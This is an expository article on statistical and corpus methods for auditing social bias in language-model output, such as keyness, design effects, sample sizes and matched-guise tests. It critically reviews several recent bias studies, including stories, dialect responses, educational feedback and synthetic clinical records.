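A reader can tell from one story whether the hero's father is alive, but has to count across many stories to find out whether a model leaves fathers out more often when the hero has a Black African name. The reader also has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Corpus linguists developed most of the statistical methods for this by studying newspapers and books, and the methods apply to model output with a few changes.

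### Keyness, and words that cluster

Suppose the word "warrior" occurs 60 times in 100,000 words of generated stories about one group, and 20 times in 100,000 words about another. If the word were equally common in both, each corpus would have about 40. The usual test for keyness, called log-likelihood, measures how far the actual counts are from those expected ones:

2 × [60 × ln(60/40) + 20 × ln(20/40)] ≈ 20.9

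Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and one above 15.1 about once in 10,000 times, so it would very rarely produce one as high as 20.9.

But the test works only if each occurrence is independent of the others, and a writer who has introduced a warrior will probably mention the warrior again. Suppose each corpus has 200 stories of 500 words. In the first, three stories have a warrior as the main character and use the word 16 times each, while 12 others use it once each. In the second, 20 stories use it once each. The word then appears in 15 stories about the first group and 20 about the second, so the group that seemed to have too many warriors has fewer stories that mention one. Running the test on the number of stories gives about 0.8, which is no evidence of a difference.

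Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this problem by counting the texts that contain a word instead of the word's occurrences. The article follows the linguist Douglas Biber, who argued that researchers should treat each text as one observation if they want to generalise about a kind of writing. Treating each word as an observation hides how the words are spread across the texts, and comparing two whole corpora gives only two observations.

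Model output can also cluster by prompt, because fifty stories written from one prompt resemble each other more than fifty stories from fifty prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of texts per prompt and *r* is the correlation between texts from the same prompt. With 50 texts per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so a thousand stories from 20 prompts would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Using the same prompts for both groups removes part of the problem.

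### How many texts a comparison needs

Suppose that 6% of a model's answers about one group contain a patronising presupposition, and 9% of its answers about another do. The second rate is half as high again as the first, which many people would consider important. The number of answers an auditor needs about each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91] / (0.09 − 0.06)² ≈ 1,200

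The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

An analyst who closely reads 20 answers about each group cannot reliably detect this difference. The chance of finding no instances is 29% for the first group and 15% for the second. There is also a 48% chance that the group with the lower rate will produce at least as many instances as the other, so the reading could easily show no difference or the reverse of the true one.

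Some patterns that close readers report are much larger than this. If nine in ten stories about one group follow a script and three in ten stories about another do, ten or fifteen stories about each group will usually be enough to show the difference. Small samples are a problem mainly for rare features and moderate differences, which a close reader can neither establish nor rule out from so few texts.

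### Groups that hardly ever appear

Counting helps most with omissions. A close reader can notice that an article quotes no asylum seekers, but the lack of an Indigenous character in a single story is not a fault. If a group appears in none of *n* independent texts, the model probably includes it in fewer than about 3/*n* of its texts. Twenty stories without an Indigenous character are therefore compatible with a model that includes such characters in up to about 14% of its stories. With 3,000 such stories, the limit falls to 0.1%.

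*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an earlier study that Shieh and Monroe-White worked on, treats omission as one of three harms, along with subordination and stereotyping. The researchers used open-ended prompts that didn't invite prejudice. Some were "power-neutral", and others were "power-laden", giving one character an advantage over another, as when a star student helps a struggling one. Racial and gender minorities were widely missing from the power-neutral texts, while the power-laden texts contained extreme ratios of subordination and many stereotypes.

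An auditor should count the results from the two kinds of prompt separately. If a group seldom appears in ordinary stories but often appears as the person who needs help, a total across all the prompts could look balanced. The models in that study are now more than two years old, so its results are weak evidence of how often current models leave people out.

To call something an omission, an auditor also needs an expected number, which someone has to choose. For medical teaching cases, the obvious choice is how common a disease is in each group. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, describes large-scale analyses in which generated cases differed substantially from real prevalence and often over-represented stereotyped groups. Simulated cases for training in the care of older people included few LGBTQ or Indigenous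 patients. Matching prevalence exactly might not be ideal, since students also need practice with patients they will rarely meet.

Fiction has no such reference point, so *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh 2026) compared models with human writers. Six models continued a line in which an animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing in the prompt indicated its gender. Each model answered every version 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, and together the models produced 23,800 stories. The data journalism site *The Pudding* had earlier collected 1,327 continuations from people, who all got the river version.

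| Writer | Male animal | Female animal | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all four places | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

Finkley and colleagues report that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares the models' stories about all four places with people's stories about the river alone. For the river, the ratio is just under five, still a large difference. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did for the river, so they didn't simply replace female characters with male ones. But when the models did give the animal a gender, it was male about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for people.

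Only 8 of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. Someone who read 20 of them would have a 95% chance of finding none, and might reasonably suspect a pattern. But even if 5% of the stories had a female bear, a sample of 20 would contain none more than a third of the time.

Software matched the pronouns to the animals, and the researchers found it accurate in a sample they checked by hand. Finkley and colleagues interpret the genderless animals as a form of erasure and suggest that developers may have trained models to avoid gender. Ordinary English could explain some of the neutrality, because people often call a bird "it", and people in the survey wrote about birds neutrally more often than about any other animal. Developers' caution also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.1 wrote male animals 65.2% of the time, when the older GPT-4o did so 40.2% of the time. Even if there is nothing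 wrong with genderless animals, the imbalance between the models' 9,673 male animals and 513 female ones still needs an explanation.

### Using counts to find the wording

Finkley and colleagues decided in advance to count pronouns. Corpus methods can also reveal differences that nobody thought to look for.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, had a Llama model write stories in Spanish from matched prompts. One asks for a story about Ana, a blind person who has a work meeting, and its counterpart makes Ana a person with glasses. Their software groups phrases that share the same root words, so "faced obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced" count together. It then gives each group of phrases a score:

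score = log (frequency in the disability stories / frequency in the control stories)

"Became an inspiration" scored 1.57, which on a natural-log scale means it was nearly five times as frequent in the stories about disabled people. "Shared laughs" scored −0.97, so it was more than twice as frequent in the other stories. The software ranks every three-sentence passage that mentions the disability by the sum of the scores in it. In one high-ranking passage, Ana proves that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support. In a low-ranking passage, Juan goes through a park in his wheelchair and enjoys the scenery.

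The ranking lets experts focus on the passages most likely to matter, but they still have to decide which ones are harmful. "Inclusive and accessible" got one of the highest scores, 4.42. It could be a cliché about disability or something a blind employee might bring up at a meeting. Desimone and Alonso Alemany recommend removing words one would expect in these stories, such as "cane", before the analysis. Deciding how many words to remove takes similar judgement. They offer the work as a proof of concept and don't report how many stories they generated or what any experts concluded.

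Berber Sardinha's article describes lexical multidimensional analysis, a method for finding sets of related words that tend to occur together. Software counts selected words in each text, and a statistical technique called factor analysis identifies the sets. An analyst then reads many of the texts and names each set. In 4,000 song lyrics, some by people and some by models, one set included "voiceless", "warrior", "storyteller" and "survivor", and the analysts called it a discourse of empowerment and resilience. Gemini's rap lyrics averaged 85 on this set and ChatGPT's averaged 26, while human rap scored about a twentieth as high as Gemini's.

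Berber Sardinha concludes that the models turn rap's political fight against discrimination into a story about personal perseverance. The gap in vocabulary is far too large to be due to chance, although the method was partly biased towards finding one, because the researchers had picked words that were unusually common in a particular source and genre, such as Gemini's rap. The conclusion about politics comes from reading the lyrics. In one, the speaker is a "warrior in this lyrical arena" with scars and struggles, but never says who caused them.

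*Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) applied this technique to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The researchers collected 1,117 academic articles about Covid-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators hadn't approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted medical standards. Keyness tests in both directions found 1,345 words typical of the articles that followed accepted standards and 553 typical of the controversial ones. Factor analysis then grouped word pairs built around these keywords.

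An expert named the groups, and the description of one refers to "seemingly rigorous" statistics that give the impression that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin save lives. Counts can show that statistical terms cluster in certain articles, but the word "seemingly" is the expert's judgement, which depends on knowing that better trials found no benefit.

Four models then answered 36 questions with and without the articles, and software measured how closely the answers resembled each group of texts. Average resemblance to the texts promoting the disputed drugs rose from 0.80 to 0.87 when the models had the articles. Salari and colleagues conclude that models align with the ideology of the documents they retrieve. But the prompt instructed the models to use only those documents, so part of the increase comes from following that instruction.

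Resemblance is also a poor measure of agreement, because an article that recommends a drug and one that rejects it use many of the same words. Without any articles, Gemini's answers scored 0.81 for resemblance to the texts promoting the drugs, yet the sample answer in the paper says the drugs don't work. With a longer prompt that described an ideology and told Gemini to reflect it, the sample answer recommended the drugs, but the score fell to 0.75. Each score covers many answers, so one example can't show whether a score is misleading, but the mismatch is a reason to read some answers before accepting a similarity score as evidence of ideology.

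### Changing who speaks or listens

*Unequal Voices* uses prompts that differ in a single phrase to test for the kind of pattern Lai saw in stories about couples. Each prompt specified a person's identity, and four models talked with that person, talked as that person, or wrote them a letter of recommendation. The conversations were about housing, health, work and everyday life. Some prompts used a queer identity, such as "trans man" or "lesbian woman", and some just said "man" or "woman". Others said "straight man" or "cis woman" as a control, because a model might treat any identity as relevant just because the prompt mentions it. The researchers collected 18,600 responses from each model in each setting.

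The researchers removed the identity terms and trained a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. It recognised queer identities more often than the others in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. They then sorted the responses by topic and compared the mix of topics between groups using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same mix and increases as the mixes become more different.

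Suppose that 5% of the responses for straight men and 30% of those for gay men are about identity, and the rest are about other things. The divergence is then about 0.06, on a scale that ends at 0.69. It would be the same if the extra responses for gay men were about gardening, so the researchers had to look at the topics themselves. They found more misgendering, discrimination and family conflict in the queer responses. Simulated medical consultations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or transition, while those with other patients covered a broader range of complaints. The letters of recommendation had many topics in common across the groups, so a model can mention an identity without making the whole text about it.

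LGBTQ annotators also read 408 of the everyday conversations with the identity terms removed and guessed whether the person was queer. From their answers, the researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's revealed the person's identity. The researchers counted the midpoint of a five-point scale as a guess of "queer", and a stricter cut-off changes one of the study's three conclusions.

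*Once Upon a Bias* keeps the storyteller and the family's country the same and changes only whether the listener is a daughter or a son. Sixteen models wrote stories of 100 to 200 words for 12 kinds of storyteller, such as a grandmother or an uncle, and 35 countries, five times each. The researchers counted words from published dictionaries of terms for "agency" (ambition and assertiveness), "communion" (warmth and care for others) and similar ideas. They also had three people compare 50 pairs of stories and judge which story emphasized each idea more.

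| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | 0.67 |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | 0.04 |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.12 |

The difference in agency is about one extra word in every two stories, too small for a parent, or an analyst with a few dozen stories, to notice. But sons get more agency words and daughters get more communion words in the totals for every one of the 35 countries and 12 storytellers, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

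The meaning of the extra words is much less certain. The three readers agreed well with each other, but their judgements of agency correlated only weakly with the count of agency words, and the true correlation could plausibly be zero. One reason may be that the software counted words about every character, so a fearless dragon raises the agency score of a story for a daughter. The communion count matched the readers' impressions much better, so an auditor could rely on it more confidently.

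Other figures in the study are also hard to interpret without reading the stories. Career words were about 112% more common in stories for sons, but they occurred only 320 times in the whole corpus. Words for low morality were 19% more common in stories for sons, which could mean that those stories have more villains or that the boys in them behave worse.

### Names, dialects and the person asking

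The stories for sons and daughters come close to testing how a model treats the person it is talking to, which many audits miss. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for studying this, called Situated Interaction Auditing. The auditor sends the same request many times and changes only what it reveals about the user, through a name, a way of writing or a stated identity.

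One study began each request for advice with "My name is" and a name that Chileans associate with high or low social status, followed by a question in Spanish. It used 118 names, half of them women's, and covered nine areas of life, including employment. Most differences across the whole set were small and not significant. For employment, though, GPT-4o mini gave more positive answers to users with high-status names, with an effect size of 0.48. This means that if one answer were picked at random from each group, the high-status user's would be more positive about 63% of the time. Users with low-status names got more hedges (words like "perhaps") and also more boosters (words like "certainly").

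Abeliuk and colleagues read this mixture of hedges and boosters as patronising. They may be right, but hedges make a sentence sound less certain and boosters make it sound more certain, and a reader would have to see them in context. "Perhaps you could ask for a raise" may be polite, while "you can certainly overcome this" assumes that the user has something to overcome.

Of the other two models, Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward the users with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 had no significant difference in tone. An auditor who found a bias against poorer users in one model therefore couldn't assume that another model has it too, or even that any bias runs in the same direction. The researchers also tested many outcomes without correcting for all of them together, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance.

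Tests of dialect rest on a more developed theory. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language, usually the one used by people with more power, is better or more correct than the rest. One example is the common American view that African American English is bad English. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue that generative AI reinforces this hierarchy by treating Standard American English as the default.

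In one experiment, ChatGPT replied to messages in ten varieties of English. Its replies contained fewer features typical of the user's variety than the messages did. The reduction was 22% for Standard American English and 28% for standard British English, but more than 84% for the other eight varieties, and over 96% for African American, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English. The replies to these eight varieties also contained more condescending and stereotyping content.

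The figures on ChatGPT's behavior don't settle how it should behave. Always answering in standard English treats other varieties as out of place, but imitating users may produce a caricature, and many speakers would find even a good imitation offensive. Smith and colleagues list harms from both approaches, so an auditor can't treat a high or low count of dialect features as a pass or a failure without first asking the people who speak the dialect.

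Sociolinguists test attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, developed in Montreal around 1960. One bilingual person reads a passage aloud in two languages or accents, and listeners who think they are hearing two people rate each one's character. Since the speaker and the content are the same, any difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the language or accent.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked for judgements about the people who had produced them, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with significantly less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty significantly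 more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Larger models were no better, and training with human feedback, which companies used to reduce open racism, widened the gap between models' statements about Black people and their judgements of people who used the dialect.

That last result is probably the most important for auditors, because if they had asked a model directly about Black people, they could have recorded an improvement while the prejudice against the dialect remained. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is now mainly a reason to repeat the test on current ones. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kearney and others, which found that such features of a user's language change the facts in models' answers. They also cite research in which different cues for the same group led to inconsistent conclusions, so a model that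 passes a test with names still needs one with dialect.

The matched guise depends on judging whether paired texts have the same meaning, which only someone who knows the dialect well can do. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works. A researcher who changes it to "he is working" changes the meaning as well as the dialect, so either change could explain a difference in the model's answers. Hofmann and colleagues used some pairs of texts with matching meanings and some without.

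### The same test in another year

Even a large, carefully matched test may give a result that holds only in the situation it describes. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) added a sentence about the place, year, listener and style of conversation to an existing stereotype test, kept the answer options the same, and tested 13 models. Moving the scene from 2030 to 1990 made one model choose the stereotypical option 9 percentage points more often. Presenting the listener as "someone unlike you" instead of "someone like you" raised the rate by 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Grok, but hardly affected Claude Haiku.

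The question asked which option "most people would consider typical". Many stereotypes were more widely accepted in 1990, so a model that chooses them more often for that year may be giving the more accurate answer. Basu and Chakraborty accept that a sceptic could say the models are only showing knowledge of stereotypes, and they claim only that a score from one situation may not hold in another. They also found that a model that avoids stereotypes isn't always free of prejudice. In a small trial with Swahili items, the models almost never chose the stereotype, most likely because they didn't understand the language well enough.

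In a separate exercise, GPT-3.5 predicted what the witness to a minor crime would do. It was 13 points less likely to predict going to the police when the prompt contained "a car was broken into" than when it contained "someone broke into a car". An auditor who used the passive in prompts about one neighbourhood and the active in prompts about another could therefore create a difference that has nothing to do with the neighbourhoods.

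### Irony, implication and harm

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a misreading that occurs every time. If a user asks for satire, a model might write that asylum seekers are naturally also to blame for the rain. A count of hostile phrases would include that sentence even though it mocks hostility, and the same error would recur across a thousand satirical columns.

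Counts of emotion words can also fail to show who feels the emotion. "The residents feared the migrants" and "The migrants feared the residents" contain the same words. Software that analyses grammar could tell these two apart, but it would have more trouble with "The mayor told residents that they had nothing to fear", where the mayor mentions fear in order to dismiss it. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, a 2026 audit of one model in several languages, compares texts about migrant men and women. The researchers counted words and also read selected outputs to see whether the migrants caused fear, felt it, or were defended by the text against a threatening portrayal.

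Implications are even harder to count, because they often have no fixed wording. "She handled the negotiation surprisingly well" suggests that someone expected her to do badly. Once an analyst has noticed this, software can easily count how often "surprisingly" comes before praise for women and for men. But this search would not find "even the chairman was impressed", which can suggest the same thing.

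Judging whether a difference is harmful requires a standard that someone has to defend. *Once Upon a Bias* states that when a parent has said nothing about a child's interests, changing the child's gender shouldn't systematically restrict what the characters can do or be. Most people would probably accept this standard, but it doesn't settle whether one extra word in every two stories restricts anybody. The paper acknowledges that its dictionary counts measure language use and can't establish a restriction.

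*Unequal Voices* allows more room for differences. Its standard is that queer characters should have the full range of ordinary experiences, except where a difference reflects a documented disparity in real life. The medical conversations come closest to failing this standard, because research on real patients documents that doctors ask transgender people intrusive questions about their transition when they have come about something else, such as a broken arm. But a patient's hormone treatment is sometimes relevant to a complaint. To separate relevant questions from intrusive ones, an auditor would need a doctor to read a sample of the conversations and judge whether each question was medically necessary.

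## Studies that applied both methods to the same outputs

Few researchers have used both close reading and counting on the same model outputs, but three teams have recently done so, each in a different order. Readers can use their results to check whether the two methods agree and what can be found with either one alone.

### A hairdressing salon in six versions

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni (2025), in *Neutral Is Not Unbiased*, wrote 100 short scenarios in which two people share some work. In one, Avery and Harlow run a hairdressing salon. Avery cuts and colours hair, while Harlow handles bookings, supplies and money. All the characters have names that are about equally common among women and men. Each scenario has six versions:

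- no gender or age
- the same, with the two names swapped
- a woman first and a man second
- a man first and a woman second
- a younger woman first and an older man second
- a younger man first and an older woman second

The researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3.1 five questions about each version. They asked what the roles suggest about each person, why the two divided the work this way, whether the division reflects common social assumptions, how a film might portray them, and which Hollywood actors could play them. Each model gave 3,000 answers. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study is now more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current models.

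Two reviewers independently scored the answers to three versions of the first 20 scenarios: one with no gender or age, one with a woman and a man, and one with a younger woman and an older man. Their rubric had 34 items, each rated from 1 (not present) to 5 (strongly present), and three of its four sections followed Fairclough's levels. The textual items covered features such as word choice, passives, presupposition and nominalisation. The discursive practice items covered, among other things, who got the leading role and whether the answer presented that as natural. The social practice items covered power, agency and stereotypes, and the fourth section was for overall judgements of bias. Scoring every item for all 1,500 answers took 51,000 ratings from each reviewer.

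Even when the scenario included neither gender nor age, the answers averaged about 2.9 from Reviewer 1 and 3.0 from Reviewer 2. The table shows the average change in scores across the five models when the scenario included gender or both gender and age.

| Section | Reviewer 1, gender | Reviewer 1, gender and age | Reviewer 2, gender | Reviewer 2, gender and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual features (9 items) | −0.009 | −0.025 | +0.047 | +0.099 |
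| Discursive practice (8 items) | +0.099 | +0.070 | −0.001 | +0.073 |
| Social practice (10 items) | +0.098 | +0.116 | +0.114 | +0.278 |
| Overall bias and impact (7 items) | +0.191 | +0.379 | +0.340 | +0.747 |
| Whole rubric | +0.095 | +0.135 | +0.125 | +0.299 |

### Framing, or the reviewers' expectations?

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni noticed that Reviewer 1's textual scores hardly changed, and took this as a sign that deeper framing, not surface wording, drives the effect. But the item on how an answer frames people's roles belongs to discursive practice, and scores for that section didn't change much either. Reviewer 2's scores for it stayed the same when the scenario included only gender. Framing also has to appear in the words, and the textual section has items on word choice and uneven praise. Averaging those two with seven others, such as metaphor and pronouns, could hide a change in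 them, so scores for single items would be a fairer test.

The overall judgements are one of four equally weighted sections in the rubric, yet they produced between 50% and 70% of each increase in the total score. Without that section, Reviewer 1's average increase is 0.063 for gender and 0.054 for gender and age together, so adding age did not raise it further, although the paper concludes that bias intensifies when the two combine. Reviewer 2's scores still support that conclusion, with increases of 0.053 and 0.150.

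Scores on some of the overall items were almost bound to rise. One item measures how strongly an answer links traits to gender, another does the same for age, and a third measures whether bias intensifies when gender and age cues combine. A reviewer would have little reason to score the third item high when the scenario mentions neither gender nor age.

The reviewers may also have expected stereotypes when they saw "she", "he" or "the older partner" in an answer, and scored their general impression. Neither the paper nor the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni, 2025), a form that accompanies it, mentions hiding the versions from them. The checklist describes the reviewers as one internal collaborator and one external volunteer. Expectations would probably affect broad judgements most and items like nominalisation least, which is the pattern in the table. A real change in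 how the models framed people could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

The limited agreement between reviewers gives more reason for caution. The researchers compared the reviewers item by item with a rank correlation. This is 1 when two people put the changes in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.39 for gender and 0.57 for gender and age. The reviewers agreed on the direction of the change for only 55% of items, little better than chance. In the overall section, where the scores moved most, the correlation was only 0.10, though it seems to compare just five model averages, which would make it very imprecise.

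In the computational analysis, Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni used the version with swapped names as a control to measure how much answers vary when nothing relevant changes. The human reviewers didn't score that version or the versions with a man first. Another check would be to take answers about the original Avery and Harlow, put in "she" and "he", and mix them with the real answers about a woman and a man. If the edited answers also scored higher than the originals, the reviewers would be reacting to the pronouns and not to anything the model did differently.

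### More praise for the second person

For the automated part, software extracted the adjectives that the models used for each person in all 100 scenarios and counted the positive ones. All five models used more positive adjectives for the second person, and Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni present this as support for the close reading. Averaging the models' figures for each version suggests otherwise:

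| Version | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender or age | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| Woman, then man | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.12 |
| Younger woman, then older man | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| Man, then woman (average of two versions) | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.17 |

The paper doesn't list the last row, but it can be calculated from the totals for all five versions counted. The second person got more praise in every row, including when that person was a woman, so a preference for men can't explain the gap. The gap could come from their different jobs or from the order in which the scenario introduces them, which is always the same.

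The paper also reports that positive adjectives for the first person rose from an average of 1.14 in neutral versions to 1.67 in versions that specify gender and age. However, those two figures match its results for the first and fifth questions with all versions combined. Its comparison of versions gives the first person an average of 1.08 both without gender or age and with a younger woman and an older man.

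The adjective counts don't confirm the reviewers' scores, but they don't refute them either, since "analytical" for a man and "warm" for a woman can be equally positive. The software also classed about three-quarters of the adjectives as neutral, so counting only the positive ones leaves out most of the description.

Reviewer 1 also read the answers closely and found compliments that imply surprise. Mistral wrote, "Despite being male, he brings artistic sensitivity to design," which presupposes that men usually lack it. For people in roles unusual for their gender, Phi-4 wrote of a "surprising aptitude in negotiation". The paper doesn't report how often such phrases occur.

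Counting can also correct a close reading. Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni write that Llama's choice of actors consistently gave men the leadership roles and women the supporting ones, even in scenarios that didn't specify gender. But in eight of the 20 scenarios for which they list its choices, every suggested actor is a woman, so no man could have had the leadership role. Emma Stone appears in 17 of the 20, and the only all-male cast is for a scenario about two people who work out together.

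The methods also gave conflicting results about the models. GPT-4o's scores rose most when the scenario included gender. In the close reading, Phi-4 had the worst bias when gender and age were combined, but its scores from Reviewer 1 rose least in that condition. Phi-4 also had the smallest gap in positive adjectives, while Qwen had the largest.

Such disagreement is common even among purely computational methods. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten recent models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. Eight tests detected gender bias related to jobs, but their rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance. Adding six weaker models made several tests more consistent with themselves but not with one another, so Guey and colleagues think the tests probably measure different things. Close reading and adjective counts are even less alike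 than these tests, so an auditor shouldn't expect them to produce the same ranking.

### Feedback for John, Emily and Alex

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) had six models write feedback on 600 school essays that contained gendered words. They measured the feedback first and then read it closely. In one experiment, they changed male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. In another, they left the essays unchanged and told the models that the student was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

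Software converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, here a list of 3,072 numbers, that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then measured the distance between the feedback on two versions of an essay and tested whether it was larger than expected by chance. Changing male words to female ones significantly shifted the feedback from all six models, though the effects were fairly small. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect.

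The students' identities affected the output of GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, but not that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models. The researchers resubmitted 300 unchanged essays and found almost no difference, so the models' randomness is unlikely to explain the effect.

The distance between two texts' embeddings doesn't show how the texts differ, so two researchers independently did a thematic analysis of feedback from the comparisons with clear differences. They found that feedback associated with girls or women was more personal and enthusiastic but also more controlling. For example, GPT-4o mini told Emily to "Avoid overly complex sentences", while it told John what he "could have used".

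Du and colleagues then counted words in samples of 50 texts. Llama used 8.54 second-person pronouns per 100 words in feedback on the original male essays and 15.78 after the change to female words, which supports the finding that its feedback became more personal. The evidence on control is much weaker. By their count, GPT-4o mini used 28 expressions supporting the student's autonomy per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Because Alex received the fewest, the gap between John and Emily is weak evidence of bias against girls. The kind of school also changed with the name, which could have affected the feedback.

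More reading might have helped explain why the word changes mattered in only one direction. The distance between two pieces of feedback is the same whichever essay came first, so gender alone can't account for this. But the two sets of 300 essays covered different topics. In one example, the researchers changed "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini repeated the new name in its feedback. The Seagoing Cowboys were real people who took livestock to Europe by ship after the Second World War, so the change altered a historical fact as well as a gender. Repeating the changed words could by itself have moved the feedback's embedding.

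The researchers didn't select feedback from the female-to-male comparison for close reading, because the embeddings showed no separation there. Readers might have confirmed that the feedback was the same, or found a small difference, such as "you must" instead of "you could", that an embedding can easily miss.

### Agency in invented medical records

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied invented mental health records, which researchers might one day use in place of confidential ones. They made up 12,960 patients by combining ages, ethnicities, diagnoses and other characteristics. Two small models, a Llama and a Mistral, wrote an initial assessment, GP correspondence, referral letters and a care plan for every patient. Together they produced nearly 104,000 texts, totalling about 62 million words.

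The team randomly selected 192 texts for grammatical analysis. Software identified clause types and expressions of modality, and the researchers checked the results. One of them, a professor of mental health nursing, read the same texts to judge whether they resembled real clinical documents. The team also counted medicines and other keywords in the whole corpus.

In the care plans, 83% of Llama's clauses and 89% of Mistral's described actions, compared with 61% to 67% in the other kinds of text. Sharoff and colleagues consider this appropriate, since a care plan sets out what people will do. The nursing professor objected that the plans were too clinical and gave too little of the patient's perspective. These findings are compatible, because a plan can describe many actions without reflecting what the patient asked for.

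The analysis of agency also depends on reading. Sharoff and colleagues report that Mistral used far fewer expressions of volition, such as "I will", than Llama. The sample contained 27 from Mistral and 44 from Llama, but Mistral's texts were shorter, and both models used about six per 10,000 words. The difference is clearest in the care plans, where the team counted 15 for Llama and none for Mistral.

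Who "I" refers to also matters. Mistral usually gave these expressions to the doctor, while one of Llama's patients says, "I will adhere to my medication regimen." Sharoff and colleagues treat Llama's sentence as giving the patient more agency. It does so grammatically, but the patient is promising to follow instructions, so a critical analyst could also read it as compliance.

The professor found problems that counting clauses would not reveal. The models sometimes recommended valproate for a woman of child-bearing age, which doctors generally avoid because it can cause harm. They also included textbook explanations of a common type of antidepressant in letters between professionals.

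The most striking evidence of bias came from counting words in the whole corpus. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in records for White British patients and 1,189 times in those for Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so their rate per record was about 24 times as high for marijuana, and it was 3.6 times as high for cocaine. In Mistral's records, the marijuana rate was only about 1.5 times as high for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British patients. The patients' other characteristics were the same, so nothing else in the prompts explains the differences.

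Reading the sample would probably not have revealed this. Even if every mention came from a separate record, only 3.4% of Llama's records for Afro-Caribbean patients would mention marijuana. The sample contained 96 of Llama's texts, probably about 64 of them for these patients, so a reader would expect to find the word in around two.

Interpreting the count still requires some reading, because a record that says a patient has never used marijuana also contains the word, though mentioning this mainly for one ethnic group would be a bias too. Llama also wrote "cannabis" more than three times as often as "marijuana", and the paper doesn't break down the uses of "cannabis" by ethnicity. If Llama tended to use "cannabis" for White British patients, the true gap in mentions of the drug would be smaller. The figures for cocaine don't have this problem with synonyms.

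### Three orders compared

Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni read 20 scenarios and then used counts to test whether the patterns held in all 100. With this order, an analyst can notice something unexpected and a computer can then count how often it occurs, but this works only if the count measures what the analyst noticed. Reviewer 1 found that men and women got different kinds of praise, but the software counted the amount of praise. It would have been better to count how often "analytical" described the man and how often it described the woman, with each of them doing each job.

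Their two methods weren't fully separate either, because Reviewer 1 did the close reading with software that flagged uneven adjectives. If the software prompted the reviewer to look for them, a later adjective count doesn't independently confirm the reading.

Du and colleagues measured first, which gives analysts less freedom to choose texts that suit their argument. But they picked some of the texts for reading because the embeddings were unusually far apart, so their examples may be more extreme than the feedback most students would get. Desimone and Alonso Alemany also measure first, using software that ranks passages about disabled characters for experts to judge. They ignore phrases whose scores are no larger than the typical variation between random parts of the corpus, which keeps experts from spending time on chance differences. Readers in both studies can reject false alarms, but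 they will miss any bias in texts they aren't shown.

In the third order, different people read and count without seeing each other's results. Baker and Levon (2015), in *Picking the right cherries*, did this with newspaper articles about masculinity. One analyst studied a corpus of 41.5 million words, the other read 51 articles, and they compared their findings afterwards. The project on refugees in the British press had also kept its two teams mostly apart. Among the studies of models, *Almost Clinical* comes closest to this, although Sharoff and colleagues don't say whether the nursing professor had seen the grammatical results before reading the texts.

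| Order | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
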